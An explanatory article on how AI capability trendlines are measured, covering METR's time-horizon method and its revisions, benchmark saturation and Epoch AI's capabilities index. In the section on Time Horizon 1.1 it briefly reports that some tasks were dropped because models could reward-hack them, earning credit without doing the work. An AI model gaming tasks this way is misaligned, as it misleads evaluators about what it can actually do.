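# Telling which trendline AI progress is on: how the measuring tools are built, checked and used

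## The rival trendlines and why it matters which one is real

A capability trendline is a curve that shows how a measured ability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems changes over time. Forecasters extend it to predict future ability. Governments, investors and AI companies use these curves to plan for the next few years, but they disagree about which one is right. Some researchers expect progress to level off. Others expect it to continue at a steady rate, though they disagree about the rate. Still others think it is speeding up because AI systems now help build their successors.

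Most of the measurements behind a trendline come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Testers use them to compare AI models. A single benchmark seldom stays useful long enough to show a long trend. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, in the newsletter Second Thoughts, described the usual cycle. Models soon learn to ace a new test, which researchers call saturation, then somebody writes a harder test, and nobody can compare its scores with the old ones.

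METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, found a way round this in March 2025. It rated each model by the length of the software tasks the model can complete, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do them. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a time horizon of 4 minutes, so it solves about half of the tasks that take a person 4 minutes. Much of the dispute over trendlines is about this measure.

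A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, released or not. Counting unreleased models can change which trendline AI progress appears to be on. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and that the data included scores of models the public had never seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at a model called Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. He thinks that reading fails once the unreleased models are included.

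### Level, slope and change of slope

People who argue about AI progress often confuse three questions: how capable models are now (the level), how fast they are improving (the slope), and whether that pace is rising or falling (the change in slope). Someone can answer the first two correctly and still get the third wrong.

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at a fixed interval, called its doubling time. Its growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where equal steps upward represent equal multiples. If growth is superexponential, the doubling time shrinks and the line bends upward.

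The METR estimates collected in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, show how hard it is to tell whether AI progress is accelerating. GPT-4 (March 2023) managed 4-minute tasks, o1 (December 2024) 40-minute tasks, GPT-5 (August 2025) 3-hour tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 12-hour tasks. As an illustrative calculation, these figures give a doubling time of about 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, then 3.7 months, then 3. The falling doubling times suggest acceleration, but METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the true value was 5 hours, the last doubling time was about 8 months and progress had slowed, while if it was 66 hours, the doubling time was about six weeks. Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell a real acceleration from a statistical artifact. A growth rate is calculated from the difference between two estimates, and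 a change in growth rate from the difference between two rates, so errors in the estimates have a larger effect at each step.

For planning, the level is the least urgent of these. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope, since it hardly matters whether the best model's true time horizon is 12 hours or 16. A simple calculation supports this. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows from 12 to 16 hours in less than two months.

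A trend can also steepen once and then hold its new pace. That is still exponential growth, only faster, and it leads to a different forecast than growth that keeps steepening. Much of the current disagreement is about which of these has happened since 2024.

### The candidate paths and what drives them

The case for a plateau starts from limits on data, computing power ("compute") and money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million and that of the next generation at $1–10 billion. If the revenue does not come, companies may cut back, and the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would slow substantially. Passenger aircraft are the historical analogue. Their speed climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off near 500 knots.

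*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) gives this view a statistical form by modelling METR's data with sigmoids (S-shaped curves that rise steeply and then flatten), treating a model's base ability and its reasoning ability separately. On this fit, base ability passed its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, just after the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, and reasoning ability would pass its own in the near future. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's later update of November 2026 found the exponential trend unbroken, with the newest models completing tasks that take a human about a work week and task length still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A plateau could still come later. An S-curve looks much like an exponential until shortly before it bends, so these results are stronger evidence against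 the predicted timing of the slowdown than against an S-curve.

A steady exponential at the older pace doubles about every seven months, the rate Bengio and colleagues take from the six years to 2025. Continued scaling drives this trend. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and datasets about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Forecasts in the safety report show compute for the largest training runs growing 125-fold by 2030 without reaching a hard limit in energy, chips or data.

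Some defenders of the older pace accept that progress has recently been faster. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and gets a reward for success) takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Spending on it can grow much faster than the total budget only until it makes up a large part of that budget. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical. He argues that on real work inside OpenAI and Google, the models handle far shorter tasks than the charts imply, and that at OpenAI the length of those tasks has recently grown much more slowly than the charts imply.

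On the third path, the pace since 2024 continues, with a doubling every three to four months. This pace is usually attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a slope two to three times steeper on three of four measures. Those three lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure showed no speed-up, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

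Superexponential growth needs a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI sooner. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has modelled this loop in the most detail. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, but its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then, on 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Zvi collects the reactions. Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4%. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that outdoes human AI researchers from around 2030 to 2027. The safety researcher Paul Christiano also expects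 very rapid progress very soon.

A doubled rate does not by itself establish a loop. It could be a single step up or have another cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the reason. Both findings can hold, because companies also spend on experiments, data and staff. In a loop, unlike a single step, the speed-up itself would keep growing as the models improve.

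With the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Bengio and colleagues set out four scenarios for 2030 in their official report, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They treat all four as plausible. At the low end, AI systems do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with substantial human support. At the high end, they match or surpass people across cognitive work. The experts reached little consensus on which trajectory is most likely. A few months earlier, the report's leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, had written in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they thought continued improvement more likely than a plateau. The report also projected that if task lengths kept doubling every seven months, models would complete tasks of several hours with 80% success by 2027. By Naam's account of METR's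 chart, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 4 hours at that success rate in early 2026.

### How far the paths diverge in two years

This illustrative calculation starts from a 16-hour task, about the length that METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that measurements at this level are noisy, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please! If the length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is 16 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours. For the superexponential path, suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first *n* doublings then take 40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months, so about 8.7 doublings fit in 24 months. The last column assumes a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year.

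| Path | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h | two days |
| Doubling every 7 months | 29 h | 53 h | 172 h | about a month |
| Doubling every 4 months | 45 h | 128 h | 1,024 h | half a year |
| Doubling every 3 months | 64 h | 256 h | 4,096 h | two years |
| First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | 47 h | 167 h | about 6,600 h | over three years |

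A higher starting point would not bring the growing paths closer together. Starting from the 40-hour week that Faisal mentions makes every figure in the table 2.5 times as large, so the ratios between the rows stay the same.

The trendlines are hard to tell apart in the six-month column. The steady four-month doubling and the superexponential path differ by only 2 hours in 45, and an interval as wide as METR's for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, would contain every figure in the column, including the plateau's. Eighteen months later, the superexponential path is more than six times as high as the four-month path and nearly forty times as high as the seven-month path.

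The curve is also very sensitive to the assumed shrinkage in doubling time. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, the task length after two years is about 2,000 hours. At 15%, it is about 295,000 hours, or almost 150 working years. Zvi similarly warns that small changes in acceleration can shift dates dramatically. With 10% shrinkage, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite length. Something must break the pattern before then, but we can't tell from the curve what will break it or when.

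A government that takes two years to pass a law may be writing it for systems that complete a month's work on their own or for systems that complete several years' work, depending on which trendline is real. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the rate at which progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for certainty can leave society exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

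### What a sufficient tool would have to do

To tell these paths apart, a measuring tool would first have to cover a wide enough range of task lengths. Tasks that suit today's models are too easy for next year's, and on the steepest path in the table a tester would need tasks that take a person more than three working years, which would be impractical for almost anyone to time on human volunteers. METR added much longer tasks to its suite in November 2026, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still warned that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult. The tool would also have to cover different kinds of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays METR's finding that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding,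 so a trend measured only on coding may not hold for other work.

Equal steps on the scale would have to mean equal gains wherever they fall. Time horizons don't fully meet this condition. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a constant rate, progress would look fast up to 30 minutes and then seem to slow down.

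The tool would also have to distinguish the paths early enough to act on the answer. After a year, the four-month path reaches 128 hours and the superexponential path reaches 167, a gap of about 30%. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was far wider than that, spanning a factor of 13.

Outsiders would need to be able to check the result, but the best evidence on acceleration is the hardest for them to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from METR's report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public must trust METR's judgment more than is ideal. McCandlish accepts this drawback but argues that a full account of what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. Naam finds the redactions irresponsible and points to OpenAI, which has published month-by-month data on its own use of AI. According to Zvi's *AI #196*,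 OpenAI has since gone further by publishing how the perplexity of its models in pretraining (roughly, how badly they predict the next piece of text) has improved over time. It asked other companies to do the same so that the industry would have a common measure of its pace.

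## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the closest thing the field has to a common measure. Unlike a percentage of correct answers, a score in hours has no upper limit, so in principle models from 2019 and 2026 can be placed on the same scale. METR has enlarged the underlying set of tasks twice since the first release, in January and November 2026.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) bases its case for using length on how AI agents fail. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, that let it work through a task in many steps. Agents often have the skill and knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together. To illustrate why length would then matter so much, suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It has an even chance of finishing a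 task of 69 steps. At 99.5% per step, it has an even chance at 138 steps, so half a percentage point of extra reliability doubles the length of task it can handle. Real agents recover from some of their mistakes, but METR found that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

### From a set of tasks to a success curve

METR first chooses tasks that require skills used in research and software engineering. A computer must be able to score every task. The original suite combined part of HCAST, which holds software tasks of widely varying length; RE-Bench, which covers research engineering in machine learning; and SWAA, a set of very short tasks.

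People with the relevant expertise are then timed doing the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of the task and ignores the failed ones. If one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up, it counts as a four-hour task. Where nobody has completed a task, METR estimates how long it would take. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for these uncertainties changes individual horizons considerably but doubling times by less than 10%.

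Next, METR runs each model on the tasks several times and records how often it succeeds. For every agent, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at a task, *t* is the time a skilled human needs for that task, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability, and the logarithms are natural. METR has *t* for every task and a record of the model's successes and failures, and it finds the values of *h* and β that best fit that record. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0)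 = ½, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon.

The formula assumes that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor, 2^β. With β = 1 the odds halve, and with β = 0.6 they fall by about a third, whether the step is from 5 to 10 minutes or from 5 to 10 hours. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve (a spline) relating human time to difficulty for AI. Their horizon estimates predicted results not used in the fit better than METR's did.

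### The 50% and 80% horizons are different measures

Many users would want a model to succeed more than half the time. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which a model reaches any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* / (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β)

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). The table applies this formula to an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

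| Required success rate | Task length if β = 0.6 | Task length if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 3 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

Both columns describe a "12-hour model", but someone who needs 80% reliability could give the model in the second column tasks two and a half times as long. Few people should trust the bottom row, because it is an extrapolation that a handful of badly specified tasks would be enough to change.

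Actual models can have curves as shallow as the one in the first column. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.58. A model with a β of 1 and a 50% horizon of 108 minutes would have the same 80% horizon. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was a record, but its 80% horizon was level with those of older models.

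The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also wider than it would be if mistakes simply accumulated with each step. The imaginary agent that gets 99% of steps right has an 80% horizon of 22 steps, about a third of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. Something besides length must make some short tasks hard for it and some long tasks easy.

If β stayed the same from model to model, the 50% and 80% horizons would grow at the same rate, and their trendlines would be parallel on a logarithmic chart. METR's charts have shown roughly this pattern. Even Witkin's highly critical essay, *Against the METR graph*, accepts that models improve at a similar rate on both measures, though the 80% horizons are far shorter. But the two can grow at different rates over a few months. Naam read METR's chart as giving Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours,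 about nine times that of Opus 4.5, and a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, only 3.3 times that of Opus 4.5. Taken at face value, these figures mean that reliability on shorter tasks improved much faster than the 50% horizon did. Part of the difference could come from the measurement, because METR had changed its tasks between the two results and 16 hours was near the limit of what the new tasks could measure.

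### The trend and its first revision

METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. The line's equation is log₂ *h* = *a* + *T*/*d*, where *h* is the horizon, *T* is the release date in months, *a* is a constant and *d* is the doubling time in months.

The March 2025 release gave a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. It also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. That possibility was quite speculative because only six data points supported it, according to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*.

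In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 (METR, 2026). Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and some were easy to "reward-hack", meaning a model could earn credit without doing the work. METR re-estimated time horizons for only some models, because several were no longer publicly available and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

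| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Those that people had actually completed and timed | 6 | 5 |
| Models measured | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old scores for models before 2023 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (interval 129–211) | 131 days (interval 107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

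The long-run figure did not change, but the recent ones did, and the change is bigger than it looks in days. Doubling every 109 days multiplies the horizon by about 10 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. METR gave no interval for either figure since 2024, and these are the ones people quote as evidence of a faster pace.

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. On the old suite, the earliest version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes. On the new suite, the same two models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes. OpenAI released them 29 months apart, so, as an illustration, the old scores imply a doubling every 6.2 months and the new ones a doubling every 4.9 months. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which can happen when testers add tasks to a pool without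 a rigid rule for what belongs in it.

METR notes that the new doubling time since 2023 falls inside the old interval, but says this is weak reassurance. The interval shows how far the estimate might move if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so their estimates should be closer together than the interval allows.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, where o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes, compared with 78 under Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better under Inspect, with a horizon of 164 minutes, compared with 122 under Vivaria. METR also ran three models on the new tasks and found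 very small differences between the systems. It concluded that the switch explained little of the overall change.

### Where the scale runs out

Estimating a model's horizon requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it solves. Lee explains that METR brackets a model's ability between easy tasks that it can solve and harder ones that it can't. If a model solved every task in the suite, arbitrarily large values of *h* would still fit the data.

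The original tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). They were long enough to measure GPT-4 but are too short to measure recent models well. The longer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 reduced the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. The new estimate is 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

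The gain in precision did not last. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. But the interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5 hours, below the point estimate for GPT-5.2, so these two results could not establish that horizons were doubling every two months.

Thirty-one long tasks provide little information about a model's horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that each takes exactly 8 hours and that β is 0.6. The formula predicts that a model with a 16-hour horizon will solve about 19 of them and a model with a 64-hour horizon about 24. Luck alone can shift such a count by two or three tasks, so a fourfold difference in horizon, or two doublings, is barely distinguishable from luck. Running the models more often would reduce the luck in each result, but not the luck in which 31 tasks METR picked.

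Faster, Please! describes Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour result as at the upper edge of METR's range, so a trendline should treat it as a rough floor. Entering it as an ordinary data point could show an apparent slowdown that comes from the tasks, while discarding it would lose the most recent evidence.

Another problem is that only 5 of the 31 long tasks have lengths based on timing people, and METR estimated the rest. In the old suite, 6 of 14 were timed, so the new suite has more long tasks but relies more on judgment about how long a person would take. If those estimates were all 50% too high, a model that solved the tasks would appear to have a longer horizon than it really has, and the model's results would not reveal the error.

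By spring 2026 some people at METR doubted that the method could keep up with AI agents. A staff member argued in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. In February, agents had already done some very well-specified jobs that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions). The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. The staff member also expected METR's evaluation team to struggle to create new software tasks, similar to the old ones, that could measure agents' true horizons through the end of 2026.

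### The update of November 2026

METR responded on 20 November 2026 with a further set of tasks. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR estimates these would take people far longer than the original tasks, and that some are more open-ended. The main result was the doubling time of roughly 3.6 months that Faisal reported.

That is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for the period since 2024 and almost identical to the 109 days on the original suite. Because the tasks and the models differ between the versions, these comparisons don't establish that progress has slowed or that the original suite was right. The January revision had already shown that a change of tasks can move the recent doubling time by 20 days. All three figures imply a pace close to twice as fast as the old seven-month trend, or faster, so a forecast of a return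 to that trend during 2026 is hard to defend on this measure.

Quoting a doubling time without its version and starting year causes confusion. MIT Technology Review attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot, although METR's first headline figure was seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gives for the period since 2023. A reader who sees "seven months", "four months" and "three months" in different articles might think that progress had sped up twice, when all three figures appear in METR's January 2026 table.

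Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development. Their update can show whether the most capable public models are still on the exponential trend, but not whether unreleased models have moved ahead of it. They also published robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended in October reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

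Timing people is much more expensive when the tasks are longer. For illustration, timing three people on each of 30 tasks of 40 hours would take METR 3,600 hours of expert work, or nearly two working years, even if everyone succeeded at the first attempt. Month-long tasks would take more than four times as much. The length of the tasks that models can do doubles every few months, so the cost of timing people on suitable tasks does too. METR can avoid much of that cost by estimating the lengths instead, but this makes the scale less certain.

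Open-ended tasks are harder to score. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its own researchers had to judge the results. Human judges are slower than a program and can disagree with each other, which adds error to each data point.

### What a horizon does not mean

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a co-author of METR's original paper, opens with the question of what it means for Claude Opus 4.5 to have a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The figure refers to how long tasks take a human, not, as one might guess, how long the model can work on its own. A task that takes a human five hours still counts as a five-hour task if a model finishes it in ten minutes, or runs for a whole day and fails.

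A task also isn't safe to hand over just because it is shorter than a model's horizon. On the curve implied by its two published horizons, Opus 4.5 would succeed at about 92% of tasks that take a person 4 minutes and about 43% of tasks that take an 8-hour day. It would therefore fail some very short tasks and complete a good many well beyond its horizon. Success declines gradually over a wide range of task lengths, and the 50% mark is just a convenient point on the curve. Even a 43% success rate can be useful to someone who can easily check an answer and try again, but 92% may be too low for someone who can't recognise a bad answer.

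A 40-hour horizon also wouldn't mean that a model could replace an employee for a week, because METR's tasks are too unlike ordinary work. Witkin quotes METR's own list of systematic differences. Automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended goals and value judgments. The tasks don't involve working with or competing against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that in real workplaces one task often depends on another, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the work well. In March 2025, when METR's chart already showed models completing software tasks of about an hour, METR wrote that models could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

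Each horizon therefore applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. Software suits the method unusually well because testers can write self-contained problems and have a computer mark the answers. To measure a horizon for legal work or hospital administration, testers would need tasks from that field and would have to time professionals doing them, and no fixed factor converts a software horizon into one for either field.

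## Combining many benchmarks into one index

A time horizon covers only the kind of task that METR timed people on. Another way to measure progress is to combine AI models' existing scores on dozens of benchmarks, in subjects from mathematics to working out where a photograph was taken. This takes little extra work, because most of the testing has already been done. But each benchmark gives useful information for only a short time.

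### Why one benchmark can't show a trend

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which was not the leader on this test, scored below 10% in early 2026. By June, GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for the company's new model. The June scores come from a corrected version of the problems, so they are not exactly comparable with the launch score.

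The same happened with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Leading models scored in the low single digits when it launched in March 2025. Eighteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 95% and Claude Fable 5.1 90%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*.

Tier 4 alone would show the best score starting near zero, climbing steeply and nearing the maximum within about 14 months. That shape comes mostly from the problems' range of difficulty. The test can't register improvement while nearly every model fails, or once the best models solve nearly everything.

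### How item response theory joins tests together

Examiners have the same problem when pupils in different years sit different papers. Their solution is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI used a standard version of it to build an index of mathematical ability:

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here *P* is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The slope *a* sets how sharply *P* rises with ability, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

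METR's formula is a special case of the item response theory formula, with θ = log *h*, *b* = log *t* and *a* = β. METR takes the task difficulties from human working time, while item response theory infers them from which models succeed.

This example sets *a* = 1 and treats a whole test as one question, so *P* is the model's score. A model with ability 0 scores 50% on a test of difficulty 0 and 12% on a test of difficulty 2, so the same ability can produce very different scores. Near the ceiling, scores change little even when ability rises. On the test of difficulty 0, a rise in ability from 4 to 5 moves the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, while on a test of difficulty 4 the same rise would move it from 50% to 73%.

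Suppose model A takes only an old test, of difficulty 0, and scores 27%. Its ability must be −1. Model B scores 88% on the old test, so its ability is 2. B also scores 27% on a new test, which must therefore have difficulty 3. Model C takes only the new test and scores 73%, so its ability is 4. Because B took both tests, we can work out that A and C are 5 units apart, even though they have no test in common.

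The whole comparison depends on B. If B's developer had trained it heavily on problems like those in the old test, we would overestimate its ability, and therefore also the difficulty of the new test and the ability of C. A real index needs many models that link the tests, partly to dilute such errors and partly to estimate the slopes as well.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with fewer than four scores. Because question-by-question results are often unavailable, it treated each benchmark as a single question and used the model's average score in place of *P*. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index, even though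 the answers would be the same.

Their program starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. It does not use release dates or computing power. Even so, the abilities of successive frontier models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45–0.67).

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does halving them all while doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale, they scored 1.81 and 2.65. By this illustrative conversion, one original unit is about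 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

A single number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. The fitted values accounted for 81% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

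Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 could have a mathematics index of 160, meaning its mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. But Epoch AI scales each of these indexes to the same level as the general one, so they can't show that AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at coding.

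The following values come from the edition that Epoch AI published at the start of September 2026. The two fixed models have no interval.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
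| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

In this edition, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI earlier put the pace at about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then, and its *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5 in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. The intervals for individual models are wide relative to this pace. Fable 5's spans 6.4 points, more than five months of progress at 14 points a year.

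Ho and colleagues estimated how much of this rise would continue if training compute stopped growing. They used three families of Llama models, each containing several sizes built from the same recipe, to measure how much ability increases with training compute, and attributed the rest of the frontier's gains to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that with compute held fixed, ability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, or 7 index points. That is about half the actual rate, so a halt in compute growth alone would slow progress but not stop it. However, the three families give very different results, and the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

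By November 2026 the highest score was 173.4, for Claude Fable 5.2, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 169.8, as reported in Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The frontier appears to have gained 11 points in the five months since Fable 5, nearly twice what the trend predicts, but some of that gain may come from revisions to the index. Epoch AI estimates all the scores jointly, so adding a model or benchmark can change an older model's score even if nobody has retested it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a report of 4 November also moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Anyone who wants a slope should therefore calculate it from a single edition, because the difference between September's 162.5 and November's 173.4 may include revisions as well as progress.

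### Converting index points into hours

When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. If the index rises 15 points a year, the horizon would double every 12 × 5/15 = 4 months, and at 14 points a year, every 4.3 months. Epoch AI doesn't specify a success rate for the horizon, but this matters little as long as the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same pace.

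The conversion in the original paper is more explicit. Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had measured, fitted a straight line relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. The result was

horizon = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

where *C* is ability on the original scale and the horizon comes out in minutes. The line accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons. Individual benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data, and SWE-bench Verified was no help at all. At 0.55 units a year the formula gives a doubling time of 4.1 months, although the paper's main text rounds it to "around 5 months". The uncertainty in the yearly rate alone stretches this to a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months.

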